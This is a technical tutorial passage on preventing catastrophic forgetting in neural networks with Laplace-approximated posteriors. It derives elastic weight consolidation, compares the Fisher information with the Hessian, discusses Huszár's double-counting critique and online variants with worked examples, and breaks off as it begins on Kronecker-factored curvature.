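# Laplace and Kronecker-factored posteriors as penalties against forgetting in continual learning

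## Catastrophic forgetting, Bayesian updating and the curvature of a loss

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of artificial neural networks to quickly and drastically lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on new data. The field of continual learning tries to prevent this, so that a network can learn one task after another and still do all of them at the end. One remedy adds a penalty to the training objective for changing the weights on which earlier tasks depend. To set the size of the penalty for each change, one can use probability theory to treat what the network learned from the old tasks as a probability distribution over its weights, approximate that distribution by a Gaussian, and carry it forward to the next task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known method of this kind, and later methods describe the Gaussian in more detail.

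### Why networks forget

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. Training chooses the weights by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions match the right answers. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes the small change in the weights that lowers the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process many thousands of times on small random batches of data.

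Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) point out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* that this recipe assumes every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the data change, the old examples drop out of the loss and gradient descent follows only the new loss. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) illustrate this with two weights in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*. Training on the first task moves the weights to a low point of the first loss. Training on the second task then moves them to a low point of the second loss, where the first loss is high. Both losses are low at another point, but the second loss alone does not steer gradient descent there.

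*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that these effects do not mostly cancel out. The same network learns both tasks well when their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

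How much of an old task a learner can in principle retain depends on the shape of the loss. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) note in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* that a learner with a convex loss, such as a support vector machine, ends up at the same solution wherever it starts, so after training on a second task it retains nothing of the first except by coincidence. In a neural network, however, many settings of the weights perform equally well. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) rely on this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which introduced EWC. They argue that if a network has more weights than it needs, some good solution to the new task probably lies close to the solution for the old one.

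Forgetting would be easy to avoid if the old data were still available, because one could train on everything. In continual learning, the data for a task are available only while the network trains on that task. Zenke and colleagues describe the goal as minimising the sum of all the tasks' losses with access to only the current one. This restriction reflects limits on storage, privacy and computation, though practitioners in industry often get around it by periodically retraining from scratch on all their data. Replay methods relax the restriction by keeping a small sample of old examples to mix in with the new ones. Penalty methods keep only the old weights and some numbers describing how much each weight matters.

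### Training as a search for the most probable weights

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$. The sum of this loss over a dataset $D$ is $-\log p(D \mid \theta)$, the negative log-likelihood of the data given the weights $\theta$.

Most training also includes weight decay, a term $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ that discourages large weights. This term has a probabilistic reading too, which *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) sets out: up to a constant, it is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with variance $1/\alpha$ for every weight. Such a distribution, which expresses what one believes about the weights before seeing any data, is a prior. Bayes' rule combines the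 prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on θ, so the weights that minimise cross-entropy plus weight decay also maximise the posterior. Ordinary training is therefore a search for a peak, or mode, of the posterior.

The formula needs the sum of the losses over all $N$ examples, while most training code minimises their average. Dividing everything by $N$ leaves the best weights unchanged but shrinks the curvature of the loss by the same factor. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2024) uses the averaged loss and therefore restores the factor $N$ when converting curvature into a variance. Leaving it out makes the posterior far too wide.

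The Bayesian view pays off when the data come in stages. Suppose that, once the weights are fixed, the data of one task carry no extra information about the data of another. Then the likelihood of everything is a product with one factor per task, and

$$p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_t) \;\propto\; p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1})\; p(D_t \mid \theta).$$

The posterior after the earlier tasks serves as the prior for the next one. Old data affect the update only through that distribution, so a learner that had the distribution could discard the data without losing anything. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, treats this match between Bayes' rule and the continual-learning problem as the basis of a family of methods. Unrolling the recursion shows that the final posterior is proportional to the original prior times the likelihoods of all the tasks, so the order of the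 tasks makes no difference. A learner that did this exactly would end with the same posterior as one that saw all the data at once.

Exact Bayesian updating is impossible in practice for a neural network of useful size. The posterior is a function over millions of dimensions with no simple formula, so a simpler distribution replaces it after every task. The result is then no longer guaranteed to be independent of task order, because each replacement introduces an error that depends on where in the sequence it occurs.

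### Gaussians, precision and the Hessian

The usual replacement is a Gaussian. For a single weight, a Gaussian has a mean μ, where the bell curve is centred, and a variance, which measures its width. The precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a narrow bell and a well-determined weight. With many weights the precision becomes a matrix Λ, and the density is proportional to

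$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\mu)^\top \Lambda\,(\theta-\mu)\right).$$

Each diagonal entry of Λ gives the precision of one weight when all the others are held fixed. The off-diagonal entries describe how weights can compensate for each other. If a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, one can change by any amount without affecting the output, provided the other changes by the opposite amount. A precision matrix without off-diagonal entries cannot represent this.

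The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic bowl, and near a minimum a smooth loss generally looks like a bowl too. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes the bowl's shape. At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, so the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the second-order one:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

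If $L$ is the full negative log posterior, the Laplace approximation treats its quadratic expansion around the minimum θ* as the negative log density, up to a constant, of a Gaussian with mean θ* and precision $H$. Here $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ at θ*.

An example with a single weight $w$ shows how curvature relates to forgetting. Let the loss on task A be $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,(w-1)^2$, which has a curvature of 100 and its minimum at 1, and let the loss on task B be $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,(w-3)^2$, which has a curvature of 4 and its minimum at 3. After training on A, training on B alone moves the weight from 1 to 3 and raises A's loss by 200. Minimising the sum of the two losses puts the weight at about 1.08 and raises A's loss by only 0.3. If A's curvature were 1, the sum would have its minimum at 2.6, four-fifths of the way to B's minimum, and A's loss would rise by only 1.28. The higher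 A's curvature, the closer the weight must stay to A's minimum to avoid forgetting. In both cases the curvatures of the two tasks add, and the best weight is the average of the two minima weighted by curvature, regardless of which task came first.

With many weights, the loss can curve sharply in some directions and be flat in others. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are the natural directions to examine, and Tatzel and colleagues show that each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Directions of high curvature have low variance under the Laplace approximation, so they are the ones the data constrain most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* that, under the quadratic approximation, moving a distance $d$ from an old task's solution raises that task's loss by at most $\frac{1}{2}h_{\max}d^2$, where $h_{\max}$ is the Hessian's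 largest eigenvalue.

Away from an exact minimum, the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and a Gaussian cannot have negative precision. The Hessian is also very large. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a modest image classifier with 1,109,240 weights, whose Hessian would have about 1.2 trillion entries. For both reasons, practitioners turn to substitutes, chiefly the Fisher information, a matrix built from first derivatives.

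The Gaussian is a further simplification. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) stresses that this shape comes from cutting off the Taylor expansion after the quadratic term, and that the true posterior may well have several peaks. The posterior of an ordinary network certainly does, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, gives a different point in weight space that computes the same function. A Laplace approximation describes only the area around the one peak that training found.

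### Three test settings

How well a method appears to prevent forgetting depends heavily on what the network has to do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings, which can often use the same sequence of data. The table uses the ten handwritten digits, learned in pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

| Setting | Given at test time | What the network must answer | Output layer |
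|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image and its task | Which digit of the named pair is it? | A separate one for each task |
| Domain-incremental | The image only | Is the digit even or odd? | One, shared, with 2 units |
| Class-incremental | The image only | Which of the ten digits is it? | One, shared, with 10 units |

A separate output layer for each task, usually called a head, removes much of the interference, because training on one task never changes the output weights of another. It also makes the problem easier than it may look, because the network is told which task each input belongs to. With that information, one could train a small separate network for each task and have no forgetting, so a shared network ought to beat that alternative as well as a network with no protection against forgetting.

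Class-incremental learning adds a difficulty that has little to do with preserving old weights. The network has to tell a 1 from a 2 even though it never sees both in the same task. Some implementations switch on output units only as their classes arrive, but van de Ven and colleagues keep all ten output units active from the start because they hold that the Bayesian interpretation of the penalty requires it.

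### Benchmarks and measures

Most standard tests reuse two old image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

Permuted MNIST makes each new task by applying one random shuffle of the pixels to every image. Goodfellow and colleagues used a pair of such tasks, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used longer sequences. A fully connected network's architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so each shuffled version is as hard as the original. All the tasks share the same ten labels, which makes this a natural domain-incremental test. By 2022, however, researchers had largely stopped using it because they considered it too artificial.

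Split MNIST is the sequence of five two-digit tasks described above. Zenke and colleagues ran it with a separate output head for each task. Split CIFAR applies the same idea to photographs, but the division into tasks varies between papers, so an accuracy on "split CIFAR" means little without knowing which version was used. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, divides CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes. Others divide CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five. Zenke and colleagues start with the whole of CIFAR-10 and follow it with five ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100.

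Nearly all of these papers report average accuracy. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. After $T$ tasks, the average accuracy is

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}.$$

Accuracy is easier to interpret alongside the results of plain sequential training, with no protection against forgetting, and joint training on all the data. Chance level also matters. In class-incremental split MNIST, a network that has forgotten everything except the last pair of digits scores about 20%, while a network with a separate head for each pair scores 50% by guessing.

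The average hides how a method got there. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues give the example of one network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and another that does the reverse. Both average 50%, although the first has forgotten everything and the second has learned nothing new. The ability to learn new tasks is called plasticity, and a simple measure of it is learning accuracy, the accuracy on each task right after training on it, $R_{j,j}$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the time the network learned them and the end of the sequence:

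$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right).$$

Large negative backward transfer means severe forgetting. Average accuracy equals mean learning accuracy plus $\frac{T-1}{T}$ times backward transfer. A stronger penalty on moving the weights usually brings backward transfer closer to zero but lowers learning accuracy, so too strong a penalty can reduce average accuracy just as easily as forgetting can.

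## Deriving the penalty from a Laplace approximation

Two tasks, A and B, are enough to show where the penalty comes from. Write $L_A(\theta)$ for the cross-entropy summed over the $N_A$ examples of task A, and $L_B(\theta)$ for the same sum over task B. Bayes' rule, with the posterior after A as the prior for B, gives

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B) = L_B(\theta) - \log p(\theta\mid D_A) + \log p(D_B\mid D_A).$$

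The last term does not contain θ, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. Huszár (2017) points out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that Kirkpatrick and colleagues mistakenly wrote it as $\log p(D_B)$. The tasks are independent only given the weights. When the weights are unknown, A's data give information about them, which changes the probability of B's data. The mistake is harmless because EWC never computes the term.

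All that the learner still needs from task A is the function $-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$, which is $L_A$ plus weight decay of strength α, up to a constant. Before discarding A's data, the learner records the function's shape near $\theta_A^*$, the weights that training on A has just found, using the Taylor expansion behind the Laplace approximation:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + g^\top(\theta-\theta_A^*) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top\Lambda_A(\theta-\theta_A^*), \qquad \Lambda_A = H_A(\theta_A^*)+\alpha I.$$

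Here $g$ is the gradient at $\theta_A^*$, which vanishes at a minimum, $H_A$ is the Hessian of $L_A$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The objective for task B is therefore

$$L_B(\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top\Lambda_A(\theta-\theta_A^*).$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the second term to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to task A. Training on B normally starts from $\theta_A^*$, where the springs exert no force, and each spring's pull grows in proportion to the distance its weight has moved.

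$\Lambda_A$ already includes the weight decay from task A, which now pulls the weights towards $\theta_A^*$ instead of towards zero. Using ordinary weight decay as well while training on B counts the prior twice.

### The Fisher information in place of the Hessian

EWC replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information. Take one input $x$, draw a label $y$ from the network's own predicted distribution, and compute the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ with respect to the weights. The Fisher information is the average outer product of that gradient with itself, over such labels and over the inputs of the task:

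$$F(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x_n,\theta)}\!\left[\nabla\log p(y\mid x_n,\theta)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_n,\theta)^\top\right].$$

Its diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared gradient for that weight. The entry is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's output probabilities.

The Fisher information $F$ has no negative curvature in any direction, because $v^\top F v$ is the average of $(v^\top\nabla\log p)^2$ for any vector $v$. It therefore always gives a usable precision matrix, even if training stopped short of a minimum, although a positive prior precision is needed where an entry is exactly zero. Kirkpatrick and colleagues list the lack of negative curvature as one of the Fisher's advantages, along with needing only first derivatives.

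A short calculation connects it to the Hessian. Differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

$$-\nabla^2\log p = \nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

When we average over labels drawn from $p$, the last term becomes $\sum_y\nabla^2 p(y)$, the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term is zero. The Fisher information is therefore the average Hessian of the loss over labels drawn from the network's predictions. The Laplace approximation needs the Hessian for the labels in the data. The two agree on average if the data's labels follow the distribution that the network predicts. Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, state this condition as having found the true probabilistic model.

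A classifier with one weight and two classes shows that the Fisher information matches the second derivative of the loss. Let the probability of label 1 be $p=1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)x$ for label 1, which occurs with probability $p$, and $-px$ for label 0, which occurs with probability $1-p$. The average squared gradient is the Fisher information, $p(1-p)x^2$, which is also the second derivative of the loss. Squaring only the gradient for the observed label gives the empirical Fisher, which is usually different. With $p=0.9$, $x=1$ and an observed label of 1, it is 0.01 instead of 0.09. Papers on EWC rarely specify how they calculate the Fisher, and van de Ven found several different methods in online code.

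For a network with many layers, the difference between the Fisher information and the Hessian lies in one identifiable piece. Let $z$ be the network's outputs before the softmax function that turns them into probabilities, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. For one example with loss $\ell$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell = J^\top(\nabla_z^2\,\ell)J+\sum_c\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c}\nabla^2_\theta z_c.$$

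The first part of the Hessian is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which does not depend on the label for softmax and cross-entropy. The second part averages to zero when the labels are sampled from the network's predictions, so the Fisher information equals the Gauss–Newton matrix at any weights, not just at a minimum. The Fisher also equals the Hessian if the second part vanishes for the real labels, as it does for a model whose outputs are linear in its weights.

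Huszár justifies the substitution by assuming near-perfect predictions on task A. This makes the second part small, since $\partial\ell/\partial z_c$ is the difference between the predicted probability and the label. But as the network becomes certain, the Gauss–Newton part shrinks at the same rate, as $p(1-p)$ shows in the example above. Near-perfect predictions therefore guarantee that the substitution's absolute error is small, but its relative error can still be large.

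Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information is better justified for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,\cdot)$ of their input. If every layer but one stays fixed, the outputs $z$ are piecewise linear in the remaining layer's weights, so their second derivatives within that layer are zero wherever they exist. The Fisher information and the Hessian therefore have the same diagonal and the same block for each layer. They differ only in the entries that link different layers, which EWC discards anyway. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used fully connected ReLU networks for their MNIST experiments, so the substitution added no error there beyond that of the diagonal approximation.

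### Sample size and penalty strength

$F$ is an average over examples, while the Laplace approximation needs a sum, so $H_A\approx N_A F_A$. If one keeps only the diagonal, the objective for task B becomes

$$L_B(\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_i\left(N_AF_{A,i}+\alpha\right)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues drop α and replace $N_A$ with a free parameter λ, which they describe as setting how important the old task is compared with the new one. They choose λ by hyperparameter search. Huszár gives a reason for leaving λ free. The Laplace approximation becomes exact with infinite data, under some conditions, but with finite data it tends to underestimate the posterior's spread.

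The value of λ that matches the derivation depends on how the code scales the curvature and the new loss. It is 1 if the code sums the curvature over all the old examples and also sums the new loss, $N_A$ if it averages the Fisher information but sums the new loss, and $N_A/N_B$ if it averages both, which is 1 for tasks of equal size. A reader therefore cannot tell much from a published λ about how far a method departs from Bayes' rule without knowing which scaling the code uses.

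### Three or more tasks

For a third task, C, the learner needs the posterior after A and B. It can't compute that, but it has just minimised an approximation to its negative logarithm, namely $L_B$ plus the penalty. So it can expand that objective around its own minimum, $\theta_B^*$. The gradient again vanishes there. The second derivative of a quadratic penalty is the same everywhere, whatever its anchor, so the penalty contributes $\Lambda_A$ and the new loss contributes its own Hessian. Repeating the step for every task gives

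$$\theta_{t+1}^*=\arg\min_\theta\left\{L_{t+1}(\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_t^*)^\top\Lambda_t(\theta-\theta_t^*)\right\},\qquad \Lambda_{t+1}=\Lambda_t+H_{t+1}(\theta_{t+1}^*),$$

starting from $\Lambda_0=\alpha I$ and an anchor at zero. Precisions add up, and there is only ever one anchor, the latest weights. Huszár derives this recursion with a diagonal matrix. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, derive it for a general precision matrix and call the method the online Laplace approximation. The learner stores one set of weights and one precision matrix, however many tasks it has seen.

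If λ multiplies the whole penalty at every task, its effect compounds, because the multiplied penalty's curvature enters the next precision matrix and is multiplied again at the next task. With λ = 3, the first of five tasks would have a weight of $3^5=243$ in the penalty for the sixth, while the fifth would have a weight of 3. Ritter and colleagues avoid this by multiplying only the new curvature, $\Lambda_{t+1}=\Lambda_t+\lambda H_{t+1}$. They also suggest using λ as a diagnostic. Since the derivation implies λ = 1, a best value far from 1 is evidence that the Gaussian is a poor approximation and gives the wrong uncertainty in the weights.

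A network with one weight illustrates the recursion. Suppose tasks A, B and C have quadratic losses with curvatures 4, 1 and 1 and minima at 0, 5 and 10, and there is no weight decay. After A the weight is 0. After B it is the average of the two minima weighted by curvature, $(4\cdot0+1\cdot5)/5=1$. Online Laplace then has a single penalty with curvature 5, anchored at 1, and training on C gives $(5\cdot1+1\cdot10)/6=2.5$. Joint training on all three tasks gives the same weight, $(0+5+10)/6=2.5$.

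### Huszár's objection to per-task penalties

The original EWC paper uses one penalty per task, each with its own anchor, instead of this recursion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that for a third task one can use two separate penalties or merge them into one, because a sum of quadratics is quadratic. In their Atari experiments, they add a new penalty at each switch between games, anchored at the current weights. In the example, the penalties have anchors at 0 and 1 and curvatures of 4 and 1, so training on C gives $(4\cdot0+1\cdot1+1\cdot10)/6\approx1.83$.

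| After task C | Weight | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Laplace, same as joint training | 2.50 | 12.50 | 3.13 | 28.13 | 43.75 |
| Per-task penalties | 1.83 | 6.72 | 5.01 | 33.35 | 45.08 |

Task A does better than it should, at the expense of the other two. Huszár explains that the network reached 1 while the penalty for A was pulling it back, so the second anchor already reflects A. Keeping a separate penalty for A therefore counts A's data twice. Merging the penalties, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose, saves memory but doesn't fix this, because the merged penalty is centred at 0.2 instead of 1.

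The bias can get large. If every task has the same curvature, joint training ends at the plain average of the minima, so each of ten tasks has a weight of 10%. With per-task penalties, each new solution is the average of all the earlier solutions and the new task's minimum. Solving this recursion gives task $k$ a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$, except for the latest of $T$ tasks, which gets $1/T$. The first task therefore keeps half of the total weight however many tasks follow, while the ninth of ten tasks has about 1%.

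In 2018, Kirkpatrick and colleagues published *Reply to Huszár: The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*, which defends the original penalties on the ground that they work in practice. That supports their usefulness but doesn't make the derivation correct, and Huszár had already predicted that experiments might fail to reveal the problem. A search over λ can compensate for the bias. In the three-task example, multiplying every per-task penalty by about 0.67 brings the final weight back to 2.5, although the weight after B is then 1.36 instead of 1. So well-tuned EWC may score well even though its penalties double-count. In Ritter and colleagues' benchmark experiments, the single anchor did better, particularly with diagonal curvature.

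Both versions remain in use, so "EWC" in a results table may mean either. In their 2022 comparison of the three test settings, for example, van de Ven and colleagues define EWC with one penalty and one anchor per past task.

Separate penalties are still possible without the bias, if each has the right centre. Huszár derives the correction. With a multiplier $\lambda_t$ for each task, the centre for the latest task $T$ is

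$$\tilde\theta_{T,i}=\frac{\left(\sum_{t\le T}\lambda_tF_{t,i}+\alpha\right)\theta^*_{T,i}-\sum_{t<T}\lambda_tF_{t,i}\,\tilde\theta_{t,i}}{\lambda_TF_{T,i}}.$$

(Huszár's printed formula lacks $\lambda_T$ in the denominator, which makes no difference when $\lambda_T=1$.) For task B in the example this gives $(5\cdot1-4\cdot0)/1=5$, B's true minimum, even though the network was never at 5. Penalties with centres at 0 and 5 then give 2.5 after C. Because the formula divides by the latest task's curvature, a small error in $\theta^*_T$ can put the centre far from where it should be when the weight barely matters to that task.

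Yin and colleagues reach an equivalent correction by a different route. They treat continual learning as storing a Taylor expansion of each task's own loss, including the gradient term. They note that this gradient is usually small at the end of a task and that practitioners usually skip it, and they omit it from their own experiments. After the first task, though, there is no reason for it to be small, because training drives the gradient of the whole objective to zero, not the gradient of the new loss. In the example, B's loss has a slope of −4 at the weight 1, balancing a slope of +4 from A's penalty. Keeping the −4 makes the stored expansion for B exactly $\frac12(w-5)^2$ plus a constant, while dropping it centres B's penalty at 1 and brings back the double-counting.

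Corrected centres also let a learner return to an old dataset. The learner removes that task's penalty, trains on the real data with the other penalties in place, and stores a new penalty. This is close to Laplace propagation, which Eskin, Smola and Vishwanathan introduced in 2004. Laplace propagation keeps a Gaussian factor for each dataset and updates the factors repeatedly, whereas online Laplace goes through the datasets once. Returning to a dataset replaces curvature measured at old weights with curvature measured near the current ones. This changes nothing for quadratic losses, because the first pass is already exact. It is impossible in a strict continual-learning setting, where the old data are gone.

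### What breaks when the losses are not quadratic

Online Laplace matched joint training in the example because the losses were quadratic, the single curvature was known exactly, and every minimisation ran to completion. With many weights, the two still match if the learner keeps the full precision matrix. Real losses violate these conditions in several ways.

The most basic error comes from dropping the Taylor terms above second order. Suppose the one-weight classifier from above has ten training examples, all with $x=1$ and nine with label 1. The loss has its minimum at $w=\ln 9\approx2.2$, where its curvature is 0.9. The table compares the true rise in loss with the rise given by the quadratic penalty.

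| Distance moved from the minimum | True rise in loss | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.94 | 1.80 |
| −1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| +2 | 1.10 | 1.80 |

Doubling the distance makes the error about seven to eight times as large, as expected when the leading error is third order. The penalty is too small for moves that make the classifier less certain and too large for moves that make it more certain.

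The stored curvature also becomes outdated as the weights move. At $w=0.2$, two units below the minimum, the true curvature is about 2.5, but the recursion would still use 0.9. Ritter and colleagues tested how much this matters by recomputing every task's curvature at the latest weights, which required access to the old data between tasks. Accuracy did not change significantly over 50 permuted MNIST tasks on a small network. This suggests that outdated curvature does little harm on this benchmark, but the experiment did not test the effect of errors in the anchors, because the recomputed version still found them by minimising the approximate objective.

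Training also does not reach an exact minimum. If training on A in the three-task example stops at 0.5 instead of 0, the loss still has a slope of 2 there. The derivation assumes that this slope is zero, so it centres the penalty at 0.5. Training on B then ends at 1.4 instead of 1, and the error carries over to all later tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their approximation by training an agent on a single Atari game and adding random noise to its weights. The agent tolerated noise better when it was larger in weights with low Fisher information than when it was the same for every weight, so the diagonal does carry information about importance. But noise confined to directions with zero Fisher information hurt performance as much as noise shaped by the inverse of the Fisher information, even though the approximation implies that noise in those directions should be harmless. They concluded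 that the method is overconfident about which weights don't matter, and considered this probably its main limitation.

Yin and colleagues turn these concerns into bounds. They assume that each task's loss has a gradient that changes at a limited rate μ and a Hessian that changes at a limited rate ρ, so ρ is a cap on the third derivative. They also assume that the stored matrix for each task differs from the true Hessian by at most δ, measured by the largest effect of the difference on any unit vector. The learner runs gradient descent on the approximate average loss $\tilde L$ over $K$ tasks, and the question is whether the true average loss goes down too. For a small enough learning rate it does, as long as

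$$\lVert\nabla\tilde L(\theta)\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{c}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(\delta\,d_k+\rho\,d_k^2\right),\qquad d_k=\lVert\theta-\theta_k^*\rVert,$$

for some $c>1$. The right-hand side limits how wrong the approximate gradient can be. An error in the Hessian contributes in proportion to the distance $d_k$ from each old solution, and the missing third derivative contributes in proportion to its square. Early in a task the gradient is large and the weights are still near the latest anchor, so the condition is easy to meet. Later the gradient shrinks while the distances grow. Yin and colleagues also show that the condition can't be relaxed much in the worst case. For two tasks and one weight, they construct losses for which violating it makes the true and approximate slopes point in opposite directions.

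Over a whole training run of $T$ steps, their bound on the average size of the true gradient contains the usual term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, a constant term, and two terms that grow like $\delta\sqrt T$ and $\rho T$. More training may therefore make matters worse beyond some point, and they suggest stopping early when the tasks are very different or the matrix is inaccurate. If the losses are convex, the growing terms disappear, but a fixed error remains unless $\delta$ and $\rho$ are both zero. Another of their bounds accounts for the limited number of training examples. More data per task shrinks most of its terms, but not the term $\frac{\rho}{2K}\sum_k d_k^3$ from the Taylor approximation, which is the cubic error from the table above.

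These are worst-case results, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates of δ and ρ may not be available in practice. The assumptions also fail, strictly speaking, for the ReLU networks in their experiments, whose gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. I read the bounds as identifying the accuracy of the matrix and the distance travelled as the quantities that matter, not as a way to predict how much a particular network will forget.

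### Why later tasks learn more slowly

Because precisions add, the penalty is stiffer for each new task than for the one before. With a single weight and equal curvatures, task $T$ moves the weight only $1/T$ of the way from its old value to the new minimum. Joint training would end at the same value, so the small step is correct when all $T$ tasks share one weight. In a large network, the growing stiffness becomes a problem if the penalty also stiffens directions that the old tasks don't need. Ritter and colleagues regarded the sharpening posterior as desirable, and expected enough freedom to remain because the Hessians of neural networks are flat in most directions.

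One remedy is Online EWC, introduced by Schwarz, Czarnecki and colleagues in 2018, which discounts the old precision before each new task, $\Lambda_{t+1}=\gamma\Lambda_t+H_{t+1}$ with $\gamma$ below 1. If every task has the same curvature $h$, the total levels off at $h/(1-\gamma)$, and each new task then moves the weight a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the way to that task's optimum. For $\gamma = 0.9$ that fraction is a tenth, however long the sequence. However, a task from twenty tasks ago retains only 12% of its original curvature. Because recent tasks count for more, the result no longer matches joint training, even for quadratic losses.

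*NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) uses a running average, $\gamma\tilde F_t+(1-\gamma)F_{t+1}$, also with γ = 0.9. This is the discounted sum multiplied by 0.1, so λ must be ten times larger to give the same penalty. The paper sets λ to 500 for permuted MNIST and 5,000 for split MNIST. Its method adds neurons when a network runs short of capacity, and the new weights start without any penalty because their Fisher information is zero.

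To explain why a network of fixed size needs such help, they analyse a simple problem from the original EWC paper, in which each task is to associate one random pattern with one binary answer. A fixed random layer turns the pattern into a vector $x$ of $M$ features with length 1, and only the output weights $W$ learn. On average, each task adds a Fisher information of $1/M$ to every output weight. By task $t$ the penalty therefore has a strength of about $t/M$ in all directions, and the objective is

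$$\tfrac12(Wx-y)^2+\tfrac12\,\frac{t}{M}\,\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=W_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{1+t/M}\,(y-W_{\text{old}}x)\,x^\top.$$

The network corrects only a share $1/(1+t/M)$ of its error on the new pattern. With $M=100$ features, that share is 99% on the first task, 50% on the hundredth and 10% on the nine-hundredth. The share falls slowly at first, then like $1/t$ once $t$ is much larger than $M$, so Raghunathan and colleagues call this a power-law decay.

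The analysis sums the Fisher information over tasks, but their experiments use the running average. In this model the running average would level off, and so would the loss of plasticity.

The diagonal approximation also causes much of the slowdown. The exact curvature for one pattern is $xx^\top$, which constrains only one direction. Its diagonal spreads the same total curvature over all $M$ weights. With the full matrices and no weight decay, a learner that has seen fewer than $M$ random patterns can fit a new one completely without altering any old answer, by changing $W$ in a direction orthogonal to all the old patterns. With the diagonal penalty, it can correct only two-thirds of its error at $t=M/2$.

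## Kronecker-factored curvature: construction, cost and what it leaves out

### What a diagonal loses

A diagonal penalty charges for each weight's movement separately, whatever the other weights do. Two weights are enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose a unit has two inputs that usually take similar values, and that the precision matrix for its two weights after the first task is

$$\Lambda = 100\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

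The unit's output depends mostly on the sum of the weights, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes it. The diagonal approximation keeps the two entries of 100 and sets the others to zero.

| Change in the two weights | Penalty with the full matrix | Penalty with the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 10 | 100 |
| (1, 1) | 190 | 100 |

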